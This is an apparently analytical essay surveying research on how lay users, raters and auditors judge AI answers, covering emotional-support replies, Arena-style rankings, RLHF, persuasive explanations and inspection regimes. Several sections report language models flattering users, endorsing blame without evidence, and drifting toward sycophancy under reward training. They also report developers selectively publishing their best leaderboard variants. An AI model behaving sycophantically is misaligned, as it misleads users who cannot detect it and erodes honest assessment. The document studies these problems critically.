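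### Comfort and agreement

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a language model's reply can do when someone wants emotional support. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's view of what happened or who is to blame. Suppose a woman writes that her sister left her out of a family dinner to humiliate her. Replying "That must have hurt" soothes her, and "Could she have thought you were working?" reframes the situation. "She wanted to humiliate you" endorses her view, although nothing in the conversation shows whether that is true. A single reply can do all three, but the paper found that how much a reply endorsed was almost unrelated to how much it soothed or reframed.

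Each behaviour has three components. Those of endorsing are agreeing about causes or motives, agreeing about blame, and raising the emotional temperature. For each component, a rater first decides whether it is present and then, if it is, rates its severity from 1 to 4. This separates raters who miss a behaviour from raters who notice it and think it mild. (The separation isn't perfect. The rubric describes the lowest severity for agreeing about motives as "No endorsement", so a rater could mark the behaviour as present and then score it as absent.)

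The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and advice and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The therapist role also increased reframing and reduced endorsing, while the friend role did the opposite. Replies in the friend role agreed with the poster about causes or motives 13 percentage points more often than those in the therapist role.

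Two raters with clinical training then scored 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults without it scored a pool of 90 that included them. Each reply had about three lay raters, whose majority vote the researchers compared with the cases on which both trained raters agreed:

| Behaviour | Sensitivity of the lay majority | Specificity of the lay majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
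| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a behaviour in which raters report it. Both trained raters saw a component of endorsing in 30 cases, and the lay majority saw it in 18 of them, or 60%. Specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour in which raters correctly report that it is absent. Where both trained raters saw no endorsing, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The two figures need to be read together, because a rater who never reported endorsing would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. The lay raters reported comfort more readily than endorsing, and saw it in 41% of the cases where the trained raters saw none.

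With only 30 cases, the true sensitivity for endorsing could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, a range that includes the 67% for reframing. So the result is good evidence that lay raters miss a lot of endorsing, but weak evidence that endorsing is harder to spot than reframing. The trained raters also had trouble with endorsing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was 0.80 for soothing and only 0.40 for endorsing. The lay majority missed 40% of the endorsing cases on which the trained raters agreed, which were probably the clearer ones. But either trained rater might have missed quite a few of the other's cases too.

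The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was from 0 to 4, averaging 2.73 for replies without a role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues infer that helpfulness ratings can hide differences in behaviour. That is probably right, but the roles differed too little in endorsing to test it well. At the rates in the full set of replies, a rater who took a whole point off every reply that agreed about motives would have scored the friend and therapist only 0.13 apart on average. Comparing the ratings of replies with and without endorsing would be a better test.

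### Higher marks for empathy

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which a person offered support to someone with a problem. Three experts in communication, a group of crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) and several language models answered 21 questions about the support, such as how far it validated the other's emotions. The measure of agreement again ran from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, with near misses costing less than wide ones. The median agreement between experts was 0.58, and between the experts and a language model 0.60. Between the experts and the crowd it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports the higher figure.)

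Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions and a third thought it showed understanding.

The researchers suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions. If so, the crowd workers noticed the same sentence as the experts but judged it by a different criterion. The crowd workers may also have tried less hard, though workers with an hour of training still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Averaging several workers' ratings didn't close the gap either.

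### Scientists reading about their own papers

Experts can fail to apply criteria they hold. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about research papers and had ten scientists and engineers test it on their own papers. The participants first commented freely on the answers, then checked them against a list of errors.

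In the free reading, all ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed the main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, and that was because the system had got the participant's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such details. Every scientist knows that a citation should be accurate, so they didn't lack the criterion. They read for substance and took the references as given, even though few people could have checked them more easily. (Lay users face a harder version of this task when they check an answer's sources.)

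Participants might have found more errors on a second reading even without a checklist, and no group reread the answers without one for comparison. But no other type of error came up for more than four participants in the second round, so the reminder to look at citations probably mattered. The system used an old and fairly small model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems.

The checklist came from an earlier stage in which scientists and a developer described the faults in 68 answers. They used 49 labels in total but shared only 20. One answer was about testing a microphone array before its first use. The developer, whose expertise was in AI, noted that the answer lacked detail. The scientist had the domain expertise to see that it left out the first main test, which led to most of the improvements to the array.

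### When votes become rankings

Lay users' judgements also affect which models look best to everyone else. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that nobody can vote on reputation, because the names appear only after the vote. The votes produce a widely cited leaderboard.

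Such rankings commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds of either one winning. An analyst can add terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + sum of (weight of each style feature × difference in that feature)

If heavy formatting helps to win votes, the formatting term absorbs some of the credit, and the scores of models that format heavily fall.

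*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) estimates how style affects votes, using about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between AI answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would move an even contest from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, and greater length by 8%. These effects are small in a single vote, but a model that always writes this way benefits in every contest. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

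The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. The original ranking correlated more strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't use these votes (0.72, compared with 0.64 for the fully adjusted ranking). Formatting may sway voters, or better models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment penalises them for it. Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment that varied the presentation of the same content could separate these explanations. Bold text mattered less in longer conversations, where it raised the odds by 3% instead of 16%. That might be because people who keep talking to a model read more closely, but people who choose to continue may also differ in other ways from those who stop.

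The site's operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully. Votes are still informative. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the original Chatbot Arena paper found agreement between the site's votes and expert judgement. Instructions may also affect how much raters favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), raters had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. But the answers were short role-plays that differed little in length, so length had less chance to affect the choice.

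Developers have an incentive to aim at whatever wins votes. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such systems reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly encourage correctness, honesty and safety.

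### Training on approval

Developers also use people's choices between answers to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how this can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency towards sycophancy, which means affirming users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

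In their idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief and the untrained language model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward model learns exactly this preference, each unit of β multiplies the language model's odds of agreeing by 1.5. The language model then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

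By the same formula, training makes the model agree less with the false belief if raters prefer corrections, and changes nothing if the untrained model never agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

Some of the flaws in models' answers come from reward models, which imitate people's preferences imperfectly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preferences differed from people's most on vague answers and jargon, and substantially on length and flattery. A model trained with these reward models may therefore be wordier and more flattering than its users want.

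Users seem to like some flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

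In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no such instruction. On a test in which a user keeps pushing for a different answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the uninstructed one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day week or to get feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

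Participants were discussing opinions and drafting emails, so they had little chance to see which version would stick to a correct answer. They were probably reacting to the versions' manner, so this result doesn't show that people dislike accuracy. The sycophantic versions also did no better than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. Extra flattery may add little beyond that point.

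### Whether users are the authority on what helps them

Marking lay users down for disagreeing with experts is somewhat condescending. Someone who wants comfort knows whether she got it, and a clinician's rubric may measure something she didn't ask for. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence for this view. They had ratings from the support-seekers themselves on nine questions, and on six of them crowd workers came closer to those ratings than experts did. They caution, however, that support-seekers and crowd workers may simply share a habit of rating generously. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who knew that ChatGPT was flattering them and valued the flattery as support. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing a user is sometimes right, since someone who has been treated unfairly may need that endorsement.

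But people can approve of a reply without knowing what is in it. If the woman whose sister left her out wants someone to take her side, and knows that the reply merely does that, an expert has no special standing to correct her preference. If she takes the reply as an independent opinion that her sister meant to humiliate her, she hasn't chosen agreement over an honest view, because she doesn't know which she received. The lay raters missed 40% of the clearer cases of endorsing even though the questionnaire asked them to look for it. Similarly, the nine scientists who overlooked invented citations can't be said to have preferred them. Some users who did notice the flattery said that they could no longer trust the chatbot's evaluation of anything, so their approval had depended on not noticing it.

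The objection still holds for much of what lay users ask for. Whether an explanation is easy to follow, a meal plan affordable or a reply kind depends largely on the person who receives it, and experts who ignored this would be using worse criteria. The objection also partly applies to endorsing, because trained raters agreed with each other too weakly for their verdict to be treated like a biopsy result. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure how replies affected people afterward, so their study can't show that the endorsing people missed harmed them. Naveed and Fain do cite some evidence of harm, from experiments on personal conflicts in which sycophantic replies made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, which affects the sister as well as the user.

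A more direct test would be to mark the endorsing sentences in a reply, explain that the model could not know whether they were true, and ask the user to rate the reply again. If she still preferred it, the experts would have little reason to overrule her about her own comfort, though they could still object on the sister's behalf.

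## The indirect cues open to lay users

A lay user who can't tell whether an answer is right can still use indirect cues, such as whether a second chatbot agrees and who built the system. Philosophers first studied such cues in cases where human experts disagree.

Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps her deposit because the paint has faded. She knows no housing law, so she asks two chatbots whether the landlord is allowed to do this. One says yes and the other says no. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls this the novice/2-experts problem. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in those opinions to judge the experts by them.

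Goldman argues that a lay person can have good reasons for believing one expert over another without sharing either expert's reasons. He is replying to another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described a lay person's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

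### Arguments

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only an expert can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. If a chatbot tells the tenant that her lease has a clause about paint, she can check the lease, but she can't judge the chatbot's claim that fading counts as ordinary wear. If the chatbot misquotes the lease, she has a reason to doubt the rest of its answer, but most of an expert's argument is usually esoteric.

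She can also look at how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, Goldman takes this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Such replies are almost useless for comparing two chatbots, since both answer within seconds in polished prose whether or not they are right.

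The tenant could stage a debate by pasting each chatbot's answer into the other. If one changes its answer, it may be responding to a better argument, or it may just be sycophantic. The debate could still help. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which debates between two language models helped people identify errors, even on tasks beyond their own expertise. A debate might do this by raising points that the tenant could check without expertise but hadn't thought to.

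### Agreement

Now suppose that both chatbots had said no. How much the second answer adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which the tenant starts from even odds, and let the first chatbot be right on 800. These are invented figures for three kinds of second chatbot:

| Second chatbot | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
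| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, and right 80% of the time | 640 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 94% |
| Shares many of the first one's errors | 720 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 86% |
| Copies the first | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 80% |

In the middle row, the second chatbot agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. They agree on 840 questions and are right on 720 of those, or 86%. The first chatbot alone is right 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds six percentage points for the tenant instead of fourteen.

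The second chatbot is right on exactly 800 questions in every row. The tenant therefore can't find out which row she is in by learning how accurate each chatbot is. She would need to know how often they are wrong together. (If they disagree, as they did about her deposit, she is back at even odds in both of the first two rows.)

Goldman makes the same point with Bayes' rule, which here takes the form:

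new odds = old odds × (chance of the first answer if it is true ÷ chance of it if it is false) × (chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that it agrees if the first is wrong)

For the middle row this is 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 6, and odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%. The last factor equals 1 whenever the second source is as likely to agree with a false answer as with a true one. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A follower who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds none, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

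According to Goldman, an expert's agreement adds support if the expert reached the view by a separate route, or listened to the other's reasons and looked for flaws in them. The tenant can't tell whether either has happened. Chatbots learn from much of the same public text and may search the same websites, so some shared errors are likely, but she doesn't know how common they are. Asking the same chatbot again probably brings her close to the bottom row. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two chatbots that independently get a date wrong will rarely give the same wrong date. Chatbots that both took the date from one inaccurate webpage may still agree on it.

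In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that an opinion adds nothing unless it is at least partly independent. He argues that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

The principle looks doubtful when followers choose their leader well. Suppose five chatbots repeat the same legal website, and the tenant doesn't know whether the site is reliable. If the developers favoured sites that had proved accurate, the repetition is evidence of the site's quality, even though none of the chatbots checked the law. Goldman could answer that such chatbots are more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one, so they aren't the blind followers he had in mind. The tenant would then need to know how the developers chose the sites, which is no easier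 to find out than whether the chatbots are independent.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own knowledge. The choices of a large crowd can then depend on what its first few members happened to know. He thinks Goldman's principle points towards this truth.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a human expert's credentials as a kind of agreement. A degree shows that established experts were satisfied with a person's grasp of the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are exam results, test scores, certificates and recommendations from professionals.

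Exam results are weaker evidence of an AI system's abilities than of a person's. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, because they require the same abilities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming this of AI and calls the mistake a fallacy of composition. In one of its examples, people see that a model detects pneumonia well on chest scans and conclude that it is good at diagnosis in general. For a tenant with a question about her deposit, a housing lawyer's recommendation of a chatbot would be better evidence than exam results, but a tenant who can consult a housing lawyer could ask about the deposit directly.

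Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The tenant should likewise discount advice from a chatbot on the website of her landlord's letting agency. This cue hardly helps her choose between two general-purpose chatbots, because both developers want to keep her as a customer.

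Goldman points out that a bias across a whole field is especially hard for a novice to spot, since the other experts she might consult share it. Chatbots' tendency to side with the user could be such a bias. The tenant can test for it, however, by asking again as if she were the landlord, with the same facts. If the verdict changes, it gives her little evidence about the law.

### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use them, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because the same statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) later. Few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is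 repeatedly right about such predictions must have some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had thousands of possible answers to choose from, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works.

Users can check many of a chatbot's answers by trying them, since a program runs or crashes and a boiler starts or doesn't. A tenant might think a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or mediocre (right 80% of the time). If she checks ten answers and all are right, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to about 85%, because a good chatbot would get all ten right about 60% of the time and a mediocre one about 11%. Even ten checks can therefore give her a strong cue.

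A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit can judge it by its answers to questions she can check. As with a test set, this works only if those answers resemble the ones she can't check and the system hasn't changed since. Lack and colleagues compare chatbots with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction because every error is visible. The tenant may never learn whether the chatbot's advice was right. If she sends a letter it drafted and gets her money back, she may have been legally entitled to it, or the landlord may have wanted to avoid a dispute.

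### Whether the cues can create trust

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that people use Goldman's cues and can gain knowledge that way. But he denies that the cues can help a novice who is really at a loss, because he thinks using them well takes the expertise she lacks.

He argues that each cue is hard for a novice to use. A novice can't tell a better argument from a more practised speaker. She would need inside knowledge of the field to judge whether experts who agree are independent enough, since scientists must constantly rely on one another and outsiders don't know how much reliance is too much. If she consults someone who rates experts, she still has to decide whom to consult. Interests are hard to compare because both sides of a dispute usually have some. Climate scientists, for example, depend on grants and prestige, and climate sceptics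 exploit this. Experts may also dispute what the track record shows, as they did with the effects of lockdowns.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question in someone else's field. Levy argues that a novice who decides between rival experts does much the same thing and will be at least as unreliable. He says people actually use the cues to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a newspaper will trust the scientists it interviews. Climate sceptics reason in the same way from worse sources, so telling them to check credentials wouldn't help.

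This objection is strongest in long public disputes where one side spends money on looking credible. Levy accepts that a record of successful repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics, but he argues that if a record were clear enough to settle a dispute, people would have used it already and the dispute would be over. That is much less true of chatbots, because developers replace them every few months and each user brings new questions, so there are always successes and failures that nobody has yet taken into account. A user who watches a program crash doesn't need to trust anyone to know that something in the code was wrong. For questions like these, a track record can give a novice trust that she didn't have before.

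The reply doesn't help much with the deposit, because a wrong answer about housing law can look just like a right one. Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of something whose success a lay person can observe, but he has in mind breakdowns that produce obvious nonsense or nothing at all. If the tenant trusts the chatbot on the law because it helped fix her boiler, she is extending her trust in the way Levy describes, and she may also be committing Lack and colleagues' fallacy.

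### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Each exchange was a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. The percentages that follow refer to these exchanges.

A word-matching program found language that claimed outside support, such as a mention of research or experts, in 31.9% of the answers. Only 1.33% contained a web address. The program was right in about two thirds of a small sample, so the share it correctly identified was probably nearer 21%, or about 16 answers for every one with a web address. But users may have seen more sources than the records contain. About 40% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something had no source left in the released data.

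Biswas and Lin found that users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers, either by checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) or by challenging (disputing the answer or proposing a correction). In the other exchanges, the user carried on. A language model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

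Users questioned answers that claimed outside support somewhat more often than answers that didn't, perhaps because the claims made them suspicious, or because chatbots make such claims on subjects that people argue about. Users also questioned hedged answers slightly more often. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after a hedge, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Questioning varied far more between conversations than it did with either cue. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned over 70% of the answers.

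The logs don't record clicks or searches, so they can't show whether users checked an answer elsewhere. If the tenant phoned a housing charity and then continued the conversation, she would count as having accepted the answer. If she stopped writing, the exchange wouldn't appear at all. A user who asks the system "Are you sure?" is consulting a source she already doubts. Biswas and Lin didn't test whether the answers were correct, so 28.7% could be too little scrutiny or more than enough.

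People look at evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 non-experts judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away on the same page. Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time, and Lack and colleagues cite a figure below 1% for the AI summaries in Google's search results. Some of the difference must come from the task, since Warren and colleagues were paying people to evaluate the system.

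Explanations made participants less thorough. Of those who got only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% of those who got one kind of written explanation and 57% of those who got another. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the system's verdict. Overall, participants followed it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

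Participants relied on indirect cues even with the evidence in front of them. Because the researchers had removed the names of the sources, some people tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. They often took statistics as a sign of credibility, although nothing on the page showed where the numbers came from. Participants also followed 63% of the verdicts that the system gave with high certainty, compared with 47% of those it gave with low certainty. Certainty was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts were wrong equally often.

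### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan and colleagues tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with a good explanation. Their 205 participants came from an American university and a site for paid online tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to history. Every question came with a short explanation and an answer presented as an AI system's choice. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations and was instructed to persuade the reader that the given answer was correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

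Participants gave the explanation itself as the reason for about 65% of their ratings. In those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The participants who named the explanation as their reason were mostly people who didn't know the answer, because anyone who recognised a wrong answer would naturally name their own knowledge instead. The figures therefore don't quite mean that explanations fooled most people. The experiment shows that a persuasive explanation gave people who didn't know the answer almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.4 points higher than wrong ones.

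The results also depended on the question's difficulty and subject. On easy questions, participants trusted right answers more (4.98, compared with 3.69 for wrong ones). On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73, compared with 4.53 for right ones). They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but much less in mathematics, law and history.

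Familiarity with AI made no clear difference:

| Familiarity with AI | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Number of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.68 | 4.60 | 38 |
| Slight | 4.31 | 4.97 | 609 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 4.79 | 3,822 |
| High | 4.46 | 4.81 | 2,883 |
| Expert | 4.17 | 4.59 | 187 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI are more vulnerable. But each participant gave 40 ratings, so the group with no familiarity was one person and the expert group was about five. Among the larger groups, people with slight familiarity were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense because judging an answer about the human throat takes domain expertise rather than knowledge of AI, and the ratings that tracked the truth were those that participants attributed to their own knowledge.

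The experiment also compared styles of explanation. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and the two most persuasive styles combined them with a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse than neutrality. Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers are most persuasive when they sound as if an expert wrote them. The evidence is stronger for citations than for tone, since six of the ten most persuasive styles were neutral, as were six of the ten least persuasive. Lack and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues as evidence that even random supporting material can raise trust.

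A citation is a good cue only if it is harder to produce for a false answer than for a true one. This used to be roughly true, because an author who invented a source risked their reputation. A language model can attach a real-looking reference to a false answer as easily as to a true one, so a tenant who asks about deposits learns little from seeing a reference. She learns more by opening it to check that it exists and is about deposits. That takes no legal training, but she may still be unable to tell whether the source supports the answer.

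### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots display some of their written reasoning, a summary of it, or just a label such as "analysing". Users can treat this text as a cue whether or not it reflects how the system reached its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that it invites deference, by which they mean handing over a judgement to the system.

Lack and colleagues argue that text such as "I initially assumed this, but on reflection I doubt it" encourages users to see the system as something that thinks, because it resembles a person thinking. This makes deference possible but isn't enough to produce it, since most people can think and one still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. A user defers only if she also believes that the system knows better than she does. They say this belief has other sources, including the old idea that machines are precise and objective and the newer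 one that AI outperforms human professionals. They therefore don't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference.

They offer no experiment of their own but describe one in which clinicians saw AI recommendations with explanations, some of which contradicted known medical facts. Instead of rejecting these explanations, some participants said that "the model must know something I don't". This fits the second part of the argument, because people who already believe a system is superior can take even a bad explanation as a sign of deeper knowledge.

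There is less support for the idea that visible reasons make a system seem more intelligent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users a page with a built-in AI assistant. Some also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis" that briefly explained the assistant's output, but it didn't reliably raise their ratings of the assistant's intelligence. Biswas and Lin's two collections of conversation logs are no clearer. Where the chatbot's reasoning was visible, users in one collection leaned towards challenging the answer over asking for evidence, and users in the other leaned the opposite way.

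A short panel on a single page is a much weaker cue than several paragraphs in which a chatbot appears to doubt and correct itself. The panel also gave reasons without imitating a train of thought, and Lack and colleagues are worried about the imitation. A closer test would give people the same answers with and without first-person reasoning, make some of the answers wrong, and count how often people followed them.

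## When institutions inspect on the public's behalf

Many people never choose to use the AI systems that affect them, and may not know that a system is involved when a bank scores their loan application or a clinic reads their scan. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that research on trust in AI has mostly overlooked these people. They can't assess each system they meet, so their trust has to come from the institutions that hold systems to account.

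### Trust in the rules

Knowles and Richards start from a standard account of trust in which a person forms a belief about how able, well-meaning and honest the other party is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. They argue that members of the public face obstacles at every step. They lack the expertise to judge one system, let alone dozens, and they can't knowingly accept a risk they don't understand. Often they also have no choice, because they can't opt out of a model their bank has adopted. Distrust puts little pressure on anyone when people have no choice, whereas customers who distrust a kettle can punish its maker by buying another brand.

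Few patients investigate a surgeon's training, because they trust that medicine has exams, licences and someone who removes bad surgeons. Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain what this kind of trust requires. There must be symbols that people can read, such as a doctor's white coat, and norms, which stay credible only if people see that breaking them has consequences. Somebody must also have the power to impose those consequences, with checks on that power. In 2021 AI had many statements of principle, few enforceable rules and hardly anyone to enforce them.

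Knowles and Richards propose that developers document their systems in a standard form and that outside auditors with legal authority examine the documents. Earlier rulings on particular systems would guide later ones, much as case law does. Lay people wouldn't have to read the documents or the rulings. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a system's workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that each person is responsible for judging the system. They still want people to be able to challenge decisions, including in court.

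The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't test its claim that missing regulation causes public distrust. It also mentions other possible causes, such as science fiction and exaggerated marketing. A more serious difficulty is that an institution can win trust without deserving it. Knowles and Richards suggest that companies could reassure people simply by making it clear that they document their systems, since a skilled person could then examine them, but this doesn't show that anyone has done so. They do say that a certificate should represent a genuine audit. They also expect the effort to earn trust to force companies to become more trustworthy, but that will happen only if people can tell a genuine audit from an empty one.

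### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an inspector reports that the mammogram tool has no serious fault. The patient's trust in the tool is warranted only if the inspector would probably have reported a serious fault had there been one. For that, the inspector must be competent, have access to whatever would reveal a fault, be independent of the vendor, and be allowed to publish bad news.

Let f be the chance that the inspector finds a serious fault if there is one, and p the chance that the finding then reaches the public. Competence and access raise f, while independence and the right to publish mostly raise p. A faulty tool gets a clean report with probability 1 − fp. If a sound tool always gets one, and the patient started from even odds, then after a clean report:

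odds that the tool is sound = 1 ÷ (1 − fp)

With invented figures:

| Inspector | f | p | Chance that the tool is sound after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled, with full access and free to publish | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| The same, but the vendor blocks half the bad reports | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| Can only submit scans, but free to publish | 30% | 100% | 59% |
| Skilled, with full access, but can't publish bad news | 90% | 0% | 50% |

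Because f and p multiply, excellent access can't make up for a vendor's power to suppress the results. In the last row, the patient learns nothing from the clean report, however good the inspector is. Like a test result, the report goes out of date when the vendor updates the tool.

### Who vouches for the inspector

The patient doesn't know f or p. She could ask whether some other body vouches for the inspector, but she would need a reason to trust that body too. Goldman advises checking what other experts think of an expert, which leads to the same regress.

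The patient can partly stop it by checking things that take no expertise. If the parties publish their terms, she can find out who pays the inspector, who can block a report and who can end the arrangement. She can learn something about p from these facts, but much less about f, because she can't judge whether the inspector ran the right tests.

An inspector's track record can help the public judge whether to trust it, for instance if later events confirmed warnings that others had dismissed. Rival inspectors can also help if each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, though inspectors who use the same methods may miss the same faults. Courts or regulators can punish an inspector for negligence. If the inspector publishes its evidence, other experts can check the conclusion, including those who want to prove it wrong.

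None of this gives the patient certainty. A reliabilist would say she doesn't need to trace the chain herself as long as each link is reliable. But she would feel just as confident if the chain included a sham accreditor, so someone else has to check it.

### METR inside Anthropic

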